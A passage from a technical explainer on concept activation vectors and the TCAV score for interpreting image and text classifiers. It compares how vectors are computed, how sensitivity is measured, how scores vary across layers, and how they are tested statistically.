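The difference of means takes one pass through the examples to average their activations, while the standard support vector machine has to go through them repeatedly. Schmalwasser and colleagues timed both on eight image networks and found that FastCAV, the difference-of-means method, was 46.4 times faster on average and up to 63.6 times faster. At the end of ResNet-50, one vector took 0.3 seconds with FastCAV and 13.8 seconds with the support vector machine. Kim and colleagues typically train 500 vectors for a concept, each with new random photographs. At those speeds, that would take two and a half minutes with FastCAV instead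 of nearly two hours.

The gap is partly due to a slow choice of classifier. In a smaller comparison on ResNet-50, a support vector machine took 2.9 seconds per vector, ridge classification (a linear method) took 0.31 seconds, and FastCAV took 0.016 seconds. Aslam and colleagues point out that the speed-up applies only to finding the vector. Computing a TCAV score still requires calculating a gradient for every zebra photograph.

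On new images, FastCAV vectors distinguished concept examples from random ones with an average accuracy of 82 to 95 percent, depending on the network, compared with 81 to 93 percent for support vector machines. The average cosine similarity between the two kinds of vector was between 0.81 and 0.90, higher than the 0.71 in the two-number example. For clinical signs in chest X-rays, both methods were about 72 percent accurate.

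The classifiers were not clearly better at the task they were trained for, probably because cancelling noise requires knowing how the noise behaves, and 120 photographs provide little information about noise in 100,000 dimensions. Fisher's linear discriminant, a classical method, cancels noise explicitly. It estimates how the entries vary together within each set, in a matrix *Σ*, and uses the direction *Σ*⁻¹(*m*₊ − *m*₋). If all entries vary equally and independently, *Σ*⁻¹ changes only the length of the difference of means, not its direction. When Schmalwasser and colleagues tried the full version on ResNet-50, its accuracy was 72 percent, compared with 89 percent for FastCAV. Cruder classifiers did better, with 92 percent for logistic regression and 93 percent for ridge classification.

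The accuracies of the two methods differed by more than 25 percentage points for 2.8 percent of the vectors, and in most of these cases FastCAV was more accurate. But at one layer of the vision transformer ViT-B/16, a support vector machine recognised a concept with 95 percent accuracy and FastCAV with 55 percent, barely better than guessing. Schmalwasser and colleagues think that in such cases the two averages lie close together compared with the spread of the points.

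For TCAV, the difference of means is a sensible default because it is faster, needs no tuning and estimates the quantity the score is about. Both kinds of vector change with the random examples drawn, but they change less as the number of examples grows.

### Checking a vector

Any two sets of photographs produce a vector, even if both are random, so the vector may not represent anything. The most common check is the classifier's accuracy on examples it was not trained on. Accuracy on the training examples is almost useless, because a flat boundary can nearly always separate two sets of points in a space with more dimensions than points. Kim and colleagues set aside a test set one third the size of the training set. An accuracy near 50 percent on the test set means that the vector has not captured the concept.

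High accuracy shows that the layer encodes the concept, but the vector may still point in a different direction from the concept. In the two-number example, the concept's true effect is (1, 0), but that vector gets a third of the points wrong, while (1, −1) separates the sets perfectly.

Another check is to rank new images by their similarity to the vector, which exposed the pinstripes in the "CEO" examples. What this reveals depends on which images are ranked. If they are all of animals, the ranking won't show that a vector for "striped" also contains "shirt".

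Kim and colleagues also used the Deep Dream technique to generate images from the vectors. They started with a random image and repeatedly adjusted its pixels so that its activation moved further along the vector. The vectors for knitted texture, corgis and Siberian huskies produced patterns that they judged to reflect those concepts. The generated images aren't limited to what existing photographs show, so this check might reveal something that no one thought to include in a ranking. But the judgement is subjective, and viewers who know that a vector is supposed to represent corgis may be more inclined to see a corgi in the image.

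Pahde and colleagues looked instead at the neurons with the largest entries in a vector and the image regions those neurons respond to most. When the concept was the timestamp, the neurons with the largest entries in the difference of means responded to it, but several of those with the largest entries in the classifier's weights responded to other things.

### Which layers a concept can be read from

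Held-out accuracy also shows where in a network a concept becomes readable. In an image classifier, Kim and colleagues found that accuracy for colours was high at every layer, while accuracy for more complex concepts, such as objects and people, rose towards the later layers. This fits the usual view that early layers in these networks detect edges and simple patterns, and later layers combine them.

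This finding doesn't establish where the network learns colours, though Kim and colleagues present it as a rough guide to where the network learns each concept. An image's colour is already present in its pixels, so a classifier could detect it from the first layer even if the network had learned nothing. The finding for objects is more informative, because a linear classifier has difficulty recognising objects from pixels alone.

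Textures fall in between. Schmalwasser and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 from scratch and computed vectors for textures after every pass through the training data. Textures were easier to read from the early and middle layers than from the last ones. Their ranking also changed between layers. "Wave" ranked first among the textures in the first of the network's four blocks and 32nd in the last, while "lined" stayed near the top throughout. During training, the accuracy of the vectors jumped at the same times as the network's accuracy.

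The layer used to compute a concept vector therefore has to suit the concept. A vector for "band-aid" computed from an early layer may represent little more than a beige patch.

### Concepts that no single direction captures

All of these vectors rest on the assumption that the concept lies in one direction. *Concept Activation Regions* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2022) gives an example where it doesn't. A network sorts photographs into tigers, lions, cows and zebras. To do this well, its last layer has to place the four animals where flat boundaries can separate them, but it doesn't have to place them so that a flat boundary separates the striped animals (tigers and zebras) from the plain ones (lions and cows).

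Suppose the tigers' activations cluster around (1, 1), the zebras' around (−1, −1), the lions' around (1, −1) and the cows' around (−1, 1). The striped animals occupy two opposite corners of a square, and no straight line can separate them from the plain animals at the other two. The striped corners and the plain corners both average to (0, 0), so the difference of means is zero and gives no direction. The network still encodes stripes, because the corner determines whether the animal is striped.

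Crabbé and van der Schaar represent a concept by a region instead of a direction. They use a kernel, a function that is large when two activations are close together and small when they are far apart. For any activation, they average its kernel values with the positive examples and subtract the average of its kernel values with the negative ones. The concept's region is where the result is positive, which in the example is the areas around the tigers and the zebras. In practice they fit a support vector machine with such a kernel, which works in much the same way but keeps only some of the examples.

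Crabbé and van der Schaar tested concept activation regions on networks that classify handwritten digits, heartbeats and birds, using 200 positive and 200 negative examples for each concept. The regions classified new examples substantially more accurately than linear classifiers did, especially in the later layers. They attribute this to the later layers having fewer dimensions. Once there are about as many examples as dimensions, a flat boundary often can't separate the positive examples from the negative ones.

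But a region has no single direction, so TCAV's concept sensitivity can't be calculated. Crabbé and van der Schaar replace the TCAV score with the fraction of a class's inputs whose activations fall inside the region. They compare both scores with the fraction of the class's inputs that show the concept, according to human labels. The correlations for the region score were 1.00 for digits, 0.99 for heartbeats and 0.86 for birds, compared with 0.60, 0.74 and 0.52 for TCAV.

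This is weak evidence that regions explain a network better. The labels show how often crow photographs contain yellow wings, but a network need not use every feature its images contain. The region score uses neither the gradient nor the prediction, so it measures only what the network encodes. If half of the melanoma photographs contained a band-aid and the network encoded band-aids, the region score would be about one half whether or not the band-aid affected the diagnosis. TCAV linked yellow wings to the American crow, a black bird, and Crabbé and van der Schaar count this as an error. They may be right, but comparing TCAV's scores with the labels can't establish that.

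Bai, Ravikumar and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Gradient*, keep the question about the prediction and drop the assumption of a single direction. They train a second function, *g*, to predict the concept from the activation, and this function can be as curved as necessary. The gradient of *g*, written ∇*g*, gives the direction in which the concept increases fastest at a particular photograph's activation. The smallest step that raises the concept by one unit is approximately ∇*g*/‖∇*g*‖², where ‖∇*g*‖ is the gradient's length. If *f* is the class's logit, the effect of this step on it is

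(∇*g* · ∇*f*)/‖∇*g*‖².

Bai and colleagues call this quantity the Concept Gradient. If *g* is linear, its gradient is the same everywhere and equals the classifier's weights. The Concept Gradient then has the same sign as TCAV's concept sensitivity and differs only in scale, so the TCAV score doesn't change. If *g* is curved, the direction varies between photographs. In the example with four animals, the product of the two numbers in an activation is positive for striped animals and negative for plain ones, so it can serve as *g*. Its gradient points towards (1, 1) for a tiger and towards (−1, −1) for a zebra. The direction of "more striped" is different for each animal, so no single vector is right for all of them.

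The difference in scale can matter when someone compares effect sizes. Bai and colleagues construct a small network in which one concept has ten times the influence of another. Because one unit of a hidden-layer entry corresponds to 100 units of the weaker concept, TCAV's concept sensitivity is 1 for the stronger concept and 10 for the weaker. The Concept Gradient gives the correct values, 1 and 0.1. They found that such extreme differences in units rarely seem to matter in trained networks.

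The main drawback is having to train *g*. Bai and colleagues copy the original network and retrain the copy to predict the concept, first adjusting only the last layer, then the last two, and so on until the accuracy stops improving. This requires concept labels and much more computation than subtracting two averages. The copy could also learn the wrong thing. If it recognises stripes from information that the original network doesn't use for its prediction, the two gradients will not point in similar directions, and stripes will seem less influential than they are.

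Bai and colleagues tested their method, the Concept Gradient, on images with human concept labels and counted how many of the relevant concepts each method ranked in its top 30. On average across layers, the Concept Gradient beat linear concept vectors by 30 percent. The advantage was only 6 percent when each method used its best layer, so choosing a better layer removes much of the linear vectors' disadvantage.

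## Measuring how sensitive a prediction is to the concept

Given a concept vector for "striped", we can check whether moving a zebra photograph's activation along it raises the "zebra" logit. Let *a* be the activation, *v* the concept vector (with length 1), and *h* the part of the network after the chosen layer, so that *h*(*a*) is the logit. A step of size *ε* along *v* changes the logit by *h*(*a* + *εv*) − *h*(*a*). Kim and colleagues divide this change by *ε* and let *ε* shrink towards zero. The result is the concept sensitivity *S*, which is the directional derivative of *h* at *a* along *v*.

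Nobody has to try out tiny steps, because the gradient already contains the answer. The step changes the first entry of the activation by *εv*₁. If the logit rises at a rate of *g*₁ as that entry increases, this adds about *εv*₁*g*₁ to the logit. Adding up the effects of all the entries and dividing by *ε* gives

*S* = *g*₁*v*₁ + *g*₂*v*₂ + … = *g* · *v*,

where *g* is the gradient of the logit at *a*. The TCAV score is then the fraction of the class's inputs for which *S* is above zero.

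In the earlier example with two-number activations, the concept raised the first number by 1, and brightness shifted both numbers together. The classifier's vector was (1, −1)/√2, and the difference of means was (1, 0). Suppose four photographs of a class have the gradients in the first column below.

| Gradient of the class logit | Sensitivity along the classifier's vector | Sensitivity along the difference of means |
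|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | −0.71 | 1 |
| (1, 3) | −1.41 | 1 |
| (2, 1) | 0.71 | 2 |
| (1, −1) | 1.41 | 1 |
| **TCAV score** | **0.5** | **1.0** |

Adding the concept raises only the first number, and all four logits increase with that number, so the correct score is 1.0. A step along the classifier's vector also lowers the second number. The first two logits depend more on the second number than on the first, so they fall. The score is then 0.5, which in TCAV means no effect, even though the network and the examples are the same in both columns.

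### What the score leaves out

The TCAV score keeps only the sign of each sensitivity, though Kim and colleagues mention that one could also use the size. Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021), in *Best of both worlds*, give a reason not to, since sensitivities have no fixed scale. But they also show that ignoring size can make a concept seem important when the network barely uses it. They trained a small network to tell vertical bars from horizontal ones in noisy pictures. The bars were red or green, and colour had nothing to do with the right answer. Changing a bar's colour changed the network's output by only 0.0011 on average, so the network practically ignored colour. The sensitivities for colour were small too, but enough of them had the same sign for TCAV to find colour significant at two of the three layers.

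Keeping the derivative's size would not solve every problem, because a derivative only describes the effect of very small changes to the current activation. For example, a network's "zebra" logit might be 10 times the amount of stripes in a photograph until that amount reaches 0.5, and stay at 5 for any larger amount. This levelling off is called saturation.

| Amount of stripes | Logit | Concept sensitivity | Change if stripes increase by 0.3 | Logit lost if all stripes disappear |
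|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 10 | +3 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 4 | 10 | +1 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The TCAV score for these three photographs is two thirds. The stripiest photograph lowers the score, even though stripes account for more of its logit than they do for either of the others. The first two photographs have the same sensitivity, although adding stripes has three times as large an effect on the first as on the second.

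Of the last three columns, the sensitivity shows what slightly more stripes would do, the next column shows the effect of a larger change, and the last column shows why the network called this photograph a zebra. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) also distinguishes a change in the output from a contribution to the prediction. It adds that the sensitivity for a single input is typically unstable, because very deep networks have noisy gradients. Counting the signs of the sensitivities over a whole class averages out some of this noise, but this isn't possible when explaining a single photograph.

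### Taking a larger step

The simplest remedy is to take a step large enough to have a measurable effect. Robust CAV, from *Robust Semantic Interpretability* (Pfau, Young and colleagues, 2021), adds a multiple of the concept vector to the activation, runs the rest of the network on the result, and records how much the predicted probability of the class changes. This requires no gradient. To summarise the effect on a class, the method takes the fraction of inputs whose probability does not fall and subtracts one half, so zero means no overall effect.

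Researchers compared Robust CAV with TCAV's concept sensitivity on images where they could measure how much the prediction depended on a concept. They took microscope images of lymph nodes and raised the contrast of the cancerous ones, so the network could learn to use contrast as a shortcut for detecting cancer. After training, they changed the contrast of each test image by 3 percent and recorded how the prediction moved, which showed how much it depended on contrast. They then checked how often each method correctly identified which of two images had the more sensitive prediction. Robust CAV was right for 92 percent of pairs and TCAV's concept sensitivity for 45 percent, slightly worse than guessing. On pictures of clothes with artificial textures, Robust CAV was right for 64 percent of pairs and TCAV's concept sensitivity for 53 percent.

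The gap between 92 and 45 percent overstates the difference between the two methods because it comes from the earliest of the four reported layers. At the other three, TCAV's sensitivity was right for 68 to 70 percent of pairs and Robust CAV's for 83 to 91 percent.

Robust CAV's advantage over TCAV is more likely to come from its unit of measurement than from its larger step. Robust CAV measures changes in probability, while TCAV measures changes in logits. If the network already gives an image a probability near 0 or 1, that probability hardly moves even when the logit does. The true answers in this test were also changes in probability, which favours Robust CAV. Step size seems to matter less. When Pfau and colleagues varied it at the earliest layer, a step of 0.1 changed the probability by 0.00002 on average, and steps of 1 and 10 changed it by 10 and 100 times as much. A derivative describes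 such a proportional response well, yet the step of 0.1 still put 81 percent of pairs in the right order, far more than TCAV did at that layer.

Using a finite step also means choosing its size. Too large a step can produce an activation that no real photograph would cause, and the network's response may mean little. Pfau and colleagues recommend a step that changes probabilities by between 0.001 and 0.1, and their results varied little over a wide range of sizes. They attribute the weaker results on clothes to a poor direction, which no step size can correct. Changing the texture moved the activations of different pictures in different directions, so no single vector matched them all.

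### Adding up the effect along a path

Schrouff and colleagues measure contribution instead. They adapt integrated gradients, a method that Sundararajan, Taly and Yan published in 2017 for scoring pixels. It starts from a baseline, an input meant to carry no information, such as a black image. It then moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real input and averages the gradient along the way. Schrouff and colleagues do this with activations. If *a*′ is the baseline's activation, their score for a photograph is

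[(*a* − *a*′) · *v*] × [average of ∇*h* · *v* between *a*′ and *a*].

The first factor is how far the photograph lies from the baseline in the concept's direction, and the second is the average sensitivity along the path from the baseline. They call the product Integrated Conceptual Sensitivity and compute it for the predicted probability, so *h* here stands for the probability instead of the logit. We can do the same calculation for the saturated photograph's logit, starting from no stripes. The sensitivity is 10 for the first five eighths of the path and 0 for the rest, which averages 6.25. Multiplying by the distance of 0.8 correctly gives the stripes' full contribution of 5.

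The averaging is unnecessary if the baseline is the photograph's activation minus some of the concept, *a*′ = *a* − *λv*. The whole path then runs along the concept vector, and adding up the slope along it gives the total change in *h* between its ends, so the score is *h*(*a*) − *h*(*a*′). Pfau and colleagues' experiment does the reverse, adding the concept instead of removing it.

With a black image as the baseline, colour scored near zero in the network that classified bars, while orientation scored about 50 percentage points for vertical bars and −50 for horizontal ones. Schrouff and colleagues also used photographs of objects pasted onto unrelated scenes, with one network trained to name the object and another to name the scene. They took each concept's score in the network whose task required it and subtracted its highest score in the other network. At the last layer of ResNet-50, the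 median differences ranged from 0.73 to 0.92 when the baseline was the activation minus a large multiple of the concept vector. They were 0.15 to 0.21 with a black image, and 0.03 to 0.06 with a baseline chosen to make the network's prediction uncertain.

The score's size depends heavily on the baseline, so a reader can't compare scores computed with different baselines. Schrouff and colleagues warn that a small value of the multiple *λ* makes every concept look unimportant, while a large one can make every direction look relevant. The method works less well in earlier, wider layers, where their scores were often close to zero even for concepts the network needed. It also takes more computation than TCAV, because it calculates gradients at dozens of points for each photograph.

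The path method's scores can rank concepts that TCAV can't separate. For the class "basketball", the ball, hoop, floor and jersey all had a TCAV score of 1. The path method ranked the ball first, then the hoop, the floor and the jersey. Ghorbani and colleagues had ranked the jersey above the ball, so the ranking depends on the method, the network or the examples.

Scores for single photographs also helped people predict what a network would do. Schrouff and colleagues asked 78 machine-learning researchers and practitioners to guess whether an image classifier would label each of 40 pictures "zebra". Those with no explanation were right 69 percent of the time. Those who saw only scores for the whole class, the kind TCAV produces, were right 65 percent of the time, and those who also saw scores for each picture were right 82 percent of the time. Schrouff and colleagues used a task that favours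 explanations of single pictures, and they picked many borderline cases, including a cross between a zebra and a donkey.

### Concepts that come in degrees

Many medical concepts are measurements, unlike "striped", which is roughly a yes-or-no property. A pathologist looks at how large a cell's nucleus is, and sorting nuclei into "large" and "not large" to train a classifier would be artificial. Graziani, Andrearczyk and Müller (2018), in *Regression Concept Vectors for Bidirectional Explanations in Histopathology*, use the measurements directly. They measure the average nucleus area in each example image, then fit a linear regression to predict this area from the activation. The regression weights form the concept vector, which points in the direction that increases the predicted area fastest. The sensitivity is again the gradient's dot product with this vector.

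They applied this to a network that judges whether a small patch of breast lymph node tissue contains a tumour. Besides area, their concepts included the shape of the nuclei and several measures of texture. Contrast, one of the texture measures, had a TCAV score of 0.75, which means that more contrast pushed the prediction towards "tumour" for three quarters of the patches. Another texture measure, correlation, had a score of 0.1, so increasing it pushed the prediction away from "tumour" for most patches.

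Graziani and colleagues also proposed a replacement for the TCAV score, because it ignores how large the sensitivities are. Their score, *Br*, is

*Br* = *R*² × (mean of the sensitivities / their standard deviation).

*R*² measures how well the regression fits, and is 1 for a perfect fit. It pulls the score towards zero when the layer doesn't encode the concept well. All the scores are then divided by the largest absolute value, so they lie between −1 and 1. Correlation scored −1 and contrast scored 0.25. One measure of nucleus shape, for which the regression was unstable, scored close to zero.

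But *Br* doesn't measure the size of the effect either. If every sensitivity becomes 1,000 times smaller, the mean and the standard deviation shrink by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. In the example with four photographs, the sensitivities along the difference of means are 1, 1, 2 and 1, and the ratio of their mean to their standard deviation is about 2.9. It would still be about 2.9 if they were 0.001, 0.001, 0.002 and 0.001. *Br* is therefore higher when a concept has a similar effect on every input. This is useful to know, but it would not have exposed the negligible influence of colour in the network that classified bars. The average sensitivity to colour would have, at least when compared with the average sensitivity to orientation.

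The derivative can be computed for the tumour network's single output or for any other numerical output, such as a predicted age or blood pressure. When there are no classes, the analyst has to decide which inputs to average over. A concept could raise the predicted age of young people and lower that of old people, and an average over everyone would hide both effects.

### When only a linear map follows the layer

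All of these measurements depend on the layer. The clearest case is a layer after which the network only multiplies by fixed weights and adds. Aslam and colleagues prove that a single vector's TCAV score at such a layer can only be 1 or 0. If the logit is *h*(*a*) = *w* · *a* + *b*, its gradient is *w* for every activation, so the concept sensitivity is *w* · *v* for every input. The sensitivity is therefore positive for all of the class's photographs or for none of them.

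This is common. ResNet-50, for example, averages the last block's output over the 7 by 7 grid and passes the result to one layer of weights, and both steps are linear. If all four photographs in the earlier example had the gradient (1, 2), the classifier's vector would score 0 and the difference of means would score 1. Nicolson and colleagues left such layers out of their experiments for this reason, and Pfau and colleagues had pointed out the effect earlier.

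Published scores at these layers can still lie between 0 and 1, because researchers average over many vectors, each trained with different random examples. Aslam and colleagues report a score of 0.533 for "necktie" at the last block of Inception v3, an image classifier, with a standard deviation of 0.507 across 30 support vector machines. These figures result when 16 vectors score 1 and 14 score 0. The average is therefore the share of vectors that score 1, not the share of photographs. If *w* · *v* is close to zero, small differences between vectors can flip the score.

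The same arithmetic affects Schrouff and colleagues' comparison of their method with TCAV. They expect a concept's TCAV score to be ideally 1 in the network that needs the concept and 0.5 in the other network, a difference of 0.5. At the last block of ResNet-50, TCAV's median differences were mostly 0 or 1, but counting signs could hardly produce anything else there. One block earlier, the medians were between 0.37 and 0.70, much closer to the ideal difference, though they varied widely between vectors.

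Late layers also tend to produce more extreme scores, even when the rest of the network is not fully linear. Pfau and colleagues found that their own class-level score moved steadily further from zero at layers closer to the output, and they attribute this to the remaining part of the network becoming more nearly linear. A score of 0.7 at one layer and 0.95 at a later one therefore need not mean that the concept's influence grew between them. Kim and colleagues read scores near the output as evidence of a more direct influence on the prediction, which is reasonable in the sense that fewer layers separate them from it.

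### Why layers disagree

In the layers before this linear part, the scores for the same concept can differ from one layer to the next. Nicolson and colleagues worked out when two layers could hold equivalent concept vectors. Let *f* be the part of the network between the layers. A vector *u* in the earlier layer and a vector *v* in the later one are consistent if adding *u* before *f* always has the same effect as adding *v* after it:

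*f*(*a* + *u*) = *f*(*a*) + *v* for every activation *a*.

Since *v* is constant, differentiating both sides gives *f*′(*a* + *u*) = *f*′(*a*), so the slope of *f* repeats after every step of *u*. Therefore *f* must be a linear function, possibly with a constant added, or a linear function plus a part that repeats with period *u*. The linear part must also map *u* to a nonzero value, or *v* would be zero.

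Neural networks are unlikely to meet this condition except where they are linear. Most use the rectified linear unit, which keeps positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Adding 2 to an input of 1 raises the output from 1 to 3, a change of 2. Adding 2 to −1 raises the output from 0 to 1, a change of 1, and adding 2 to −3 leaves the output at 0. No single *v* can match all three changes. Nicolson and colleagues searched ResNet-50 for the later vector that came closest to matching an earlier "striped" vector, but even that vector left an error. Ordinary concept vectors did worse than this optimised one but better than vectors trained on random images.

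Different vectors can still have TCAV scores on the same side of 0.5, so Nicolson and colleagues also measured how often the scores fall on different sides. For each pair of a concept and a class, they counted the layers at which the TCAV score was above the average for random vectors, which is usually close to 0.5. Their consistency score is 1 if all the layers fall on the same side and 0 if they split evenly. With eight layers, a split of six to two gives 0.5.

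| Network and data | Pairs tested | Mean consistency | Pairs at or below 0.5 | Pairs at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, Elements | 690 | 0.841 | 23% | 5.5% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 96 | 0.868 | 14% | 2.1% |

If each of eight layers showed a positive or negative influence at random, the average would be about 0.27, so the layers agree far more than they would by chance. But someone who tests only one layer has a real risk of picking one that contradicts others. In the Elements network, the score for "cross" in the class "solid red squares" indicated a positive influence at one layer and a negative one at the next. Poor vectors don't explain this, since the classifiers for shapes were more than 93 percent accurate at every layer tested.

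Nicolson and colleagues suspect that each layer represents a different aspect of the concept. When they generated images from the vectors for "car", the earlier layers gave box-like shapes and the later ones gave recognisable parts of cars. If they are right, contradictory scores from two layers may both be correct, because one measures the influence of box-like shapes and the other measures the influence of cars.

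### Can one layer stand in for the others?

E-TCAV, a method from Aslam and colleagues, computes the score only at the penultimate layer and uses it as an estimate for roughly the last five layers. A linear map follows the penultimate layer, so *w* · *v* replaces all the gradients. In their tests on face photographs, the method reduced the running time by 13 to 32 percent.

To check the estimate, they compared TCAV scores at the penultimate layer with scores at five earlier layers, using three image networks on four datasets. They measured agreement as 1 minus the difference between the two layers' scores, averaged over concepts. Agreement exceeded 0.75 in 45 of the 60 comparisons when the concept vector was the difference of means, and in 35 when it came from a support vector machine. For a language model that detects toxic comments, agreement was perfect at all five layers with the difference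 of means and between 0.44 and 0.70 with support vector machines.

Some of this agreement is automatic. In ResNet-50 and Inception v3, the penultimate layer is the last block's output averaged over the grid. Averaging is linear, so it maps the difference of means in the last block exactly to the difference of means in the penultimate layer, and the two layers must give the same score if the examples are the same. This accounts for eight of the 45 high values. A threshold of 0.75 is also lenient, because two scores drawn at random between 0 and 1 would have an average agreement of 0.67.

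The two sets of results conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Both find that late layers usually agree, but that a substantial minority do not. The studies also measure agreement differently. Nicolson and colleagues count scores of 0.45 and 0.55 as a disagreement because they lie on opposite sides of one half, but on Aslam and colleagues' measure their agreement is 0.9. Scores of 0.6 and 1 have an agreement of only 0.6 on that measure, although both suggest a positive influence.

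Nicolson and colleagues and Pfau and colleagues advise computing vectors at several layers, but Aslam and colleagues consider this redundant near the end of a network. Their own results give reasons for caution. For "striped" in ResNet-50 on ImageNet, agreement with the difference of means was perfect at the last block, as it has to be, but fell to 0.66, 0.63, 0.35 and 0.24 at the blocks before it. In DenseNet-121 on face photographs, it was 0.2 at the layer closest to the penultimate one. Aslam and colleagues recommend support vector machines for complex data such as ImageNet. These gave higher agreement in ResNet-50, but it still dropped to 0.44 at the earliest of the five layers.

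An auditor can tell whether a particular network is one of the exceptions only by computing the scores that E-TCAV is meant to avoid. The penultimate layer is useful for a quick first look at many concepts. For any concept that matters to a decision, it makes sense to also test several earlier layers where the vector classifies new examples well, and to report all the scores, even if they conflict.

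## How much the score changes with the random examples

Two runs of TCAV on the same network with the same photographs of stripes usually give different scores, because each run draws new random photographs as negative examples. Even a vector trained on two random sets can give a score far from one half by chance. We need to know how much scores vary between runs before we can interpret a score of 0.7.

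### Testing a score against one half

Kim and colleagues train the vector many times, typically 500, with a new random set each time, and apply a two-sided t-test to the scores. If the *s* scores have a mean of *m* and a standard deviation of *d* (roughly their typical distance from the mean), the test calculates

*t* = (*m* − 0.5) / (*d*/√*s*).

A value of *t* far from zero would be unlikely if the true average were 0.5. The test is two-sided because a concept can pass by either lowering or raising the logit. The usual threshold allows a 5 percent chance of a false alarm. Kim and colleagues divide their threshold by two, a Bonferroni correction for testing two hypotheses.

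In experiments on the image classifier GoogLeNet, the test excluded a misleading result. At one layer, "dotted" had a high score for the class "zebra", but its scores were not consistent enough to pass. Among the vectors that passed, "striped" always ranked as the most important concept.

The test is easier to pass with more runs. Suppose the scores have a standard deviation of 0.1 and the significance threshold is 2.5 percent. The average then has to reach about 0.54 to pass with 30 runs, but only 0.511 with 500. A significant result therefore doesn't mean the influence is large.

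With only two runs, the test is almost impossible to pass. Scores of 0.88 and 0.92 fail, although both are high and close together. The sample call in Kim and colleagues' published code uses two random sets, and Captum's *TCAV Image*, a tutorial for a software library for explaining neural networks, also pairs "striped" with two random sets. These examples are probably meant to show how the software runs, but someone who copies them will learn very little from the test.

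Correcting for two hypotheses is also not enough for a large audit. Testing 50 concepts at 10 layers requires 500 tests. At a threshold of 2.5 percent, we would expect 12 or 13 false alarms even if no concept had any effect. A Bonferroni correction for all 500 tests would lower the threshold to 0.01 percent.

A concept can influence the network and still fail the test. For example, if a concept strongly raises the logit for half of a class's photographs and strongly lowers it for the other half, its score is 0.5.

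### When every run shares the same positive examples

More seriously, the t-test treats the runs as independent, even though in the usual procedure they all use the same positive examples.

Suppose someone picks 50 random photographs and labels them "striped". With the difference of means as the vector (its length doesn't matter here), the concept sensitivity for a zebra photograph is

*S* = *g* · *p* − *g* · *r*,

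where *g* is the gradient, *p* is the average activation of the 50 mislabelled photographs, and *r* is the average activation of the random negatives. A new run changes only *r*. If *g* · *p* happens to be higher than it would be for most random sets, most runs will give a positive sensitivity. Repeating the training 500 times then confirms the accident instead of exposing it.

Suppose the two sets are equally large and their averages are normally distributed. Then the fraction of runs in which one photograph's sensitivity is positive is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. With 500 runs, a concept fails the test only if this fraction is between about 0.45 and 0.55, so for a single photograph, about nine in ten meaningless concepts would pass. The average over a varied class is closer to 0.5, but the scores also vary less between runs, so the test can still be easy to pass.

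Nicolson and colleagues instead train 30 vectors for each concept, and also train vectors on pairs of random sets. They then use Welch's t-test, which allows the two groups to have different variances, to check whether the average scores differ at a significance threshold of 1 percent. The random vectors' average score is usually close to 0.5 because swapping the two random sets reverses the vector and turns a score of 0.7 into 0.3.

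This comparison helps when random vectors don't average 0.5, but it still uses averages, so a meaningless concept with an unusual set of positive examples can pass. A stricter test would be to create many meaningless concepts, each with its own fixed set of random positive examples, and check whether the real concept's average is more extreme than nearly all of theirs.

A permutation test typically shuffles the labels of the positive and negative examples, trains vectors on the shuffled sets, and counts how often they give a result as extreme as the one from the real labels. Pfau and colleagues compared this test with the t-test, using a texture concept and the class "great white shark", which they chose because the two seemed unrelated. In this worst-case analysis, TCAV had a false positive rate of 100 percent with the t-test and 60 percent with the permutation test. For their own method,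 Robust CAV, the rates were 93 and 13 percent.

Some of these false positives may be real effects. Sharks look smooth in photographs, so a network could reasonably lower its "shark" logit when it detects a strong texture, and a two-sided test would detect this. But changing only the test reduced Robust CAV's rate from 93 to 13 percent, so the choice of test strongly affects the rate.

Even a good test can't detect entanglement, because a second concept in the positive examples affects every run in the same way.

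### How the vector settles down

In *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, Julia Wenkmann and Damien Garreau worked out how quickly a vector stabilises as the number of random examples, *N*, grows. They kept the positive examples fixed because labelled examples are scarce (about 50 for a typical Broden concept) and random ones are easy to get. They measured variability as the sum of the variances of the vector's entries.

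For the difference of means, the result takes one step. The positive average never changes, so only the random average varies. The variance of an average of *N* independent examples is the variance of a single example divided by *N*. If *V* is the total variance of one random example's activation, the vector's variance is

*V*/*N*.

Using ten times as many random examples therefore reduces the variance to a tenth, and the typical distance between two runs' vectors to about a third. Wenkmann and Garreau prove that, under mild conditions, the variance of vectors from logistic regression and support vector machines also falls in proportion to 1/*N* once *N* is large enough.

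They tested this on photographs, tables of personal data, film reviews, and models that combine images and text. For each value of *N* between 10 and 300, they computed 50 vectors and measured how much they varied. They report that the variance fell roughly as 1/*N* in all four cases.

However, the fitted curves differ greatly between methods of computing the vector. If the variance were exactly proportional to 1/*N*, going from 10 to 300 random examples would divide it by 30. At the second block of ResNet-50, it fell by a factor of 21 for the difference of means, 7 for logistic regression and only 1.6 for support vector machines, the default in the original software. The rule may still hold for support vector machines with far more examples, but it describes them poorly in this range. Randomness in classifier training may also contribute.

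### Why the score can keep moving

A concept sensitivity is the dot product of a fixed gradient with the concept vector, so its variance also falls as 1/*N*. The TCAV score depends only on the signs of the sensitivities, so this reasoning does not carry over to it.

Suppose a photograph's sensitivity would be *μ* with unlimited random examples, and the value measured with *N* examples varies around *μ* with a standard deviation of *σ*/√*N*. If *μ* is a tenth of *σ*, the measured sensitivity has the wrong sign in 38 percent of runs with 10 examples and in 4 percent with 300. If *μ* is a hundredth of *σ*, the sign is wrong in 43 percent of runs with 300 examples, and reducing that to 4 percent takes 30,000 examples. If *μ* is zero, the measured sensitivity is equally likely to be positive or negative, however large *N* is.

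Wenkmann and Garreau call such inputs borderline points. Even if a class contains hundreds of them, their flips may not cancel out, because the same vector determines all their signs. If a fifth of a class's photographs flip together, the score can jump between 0.6 and 0.8 from one run to the next.

They observed that the score's variance often falls at first and then levels off, and they attribute this largely to borderline points. Their fitted curves suggest that the type of vector also matters. The table gives the score's standard deviation between runs, calculated from those curves.

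| Network and layer | Support vector machine, 10 random examples | Support vector machine, 300 | Difference of means, 10 | Difference of means, 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, second block | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| ResNet-50, third block | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Film-review classifier, encoder layer 2 | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| Film-review classifier, encoder layer 4 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.04 |

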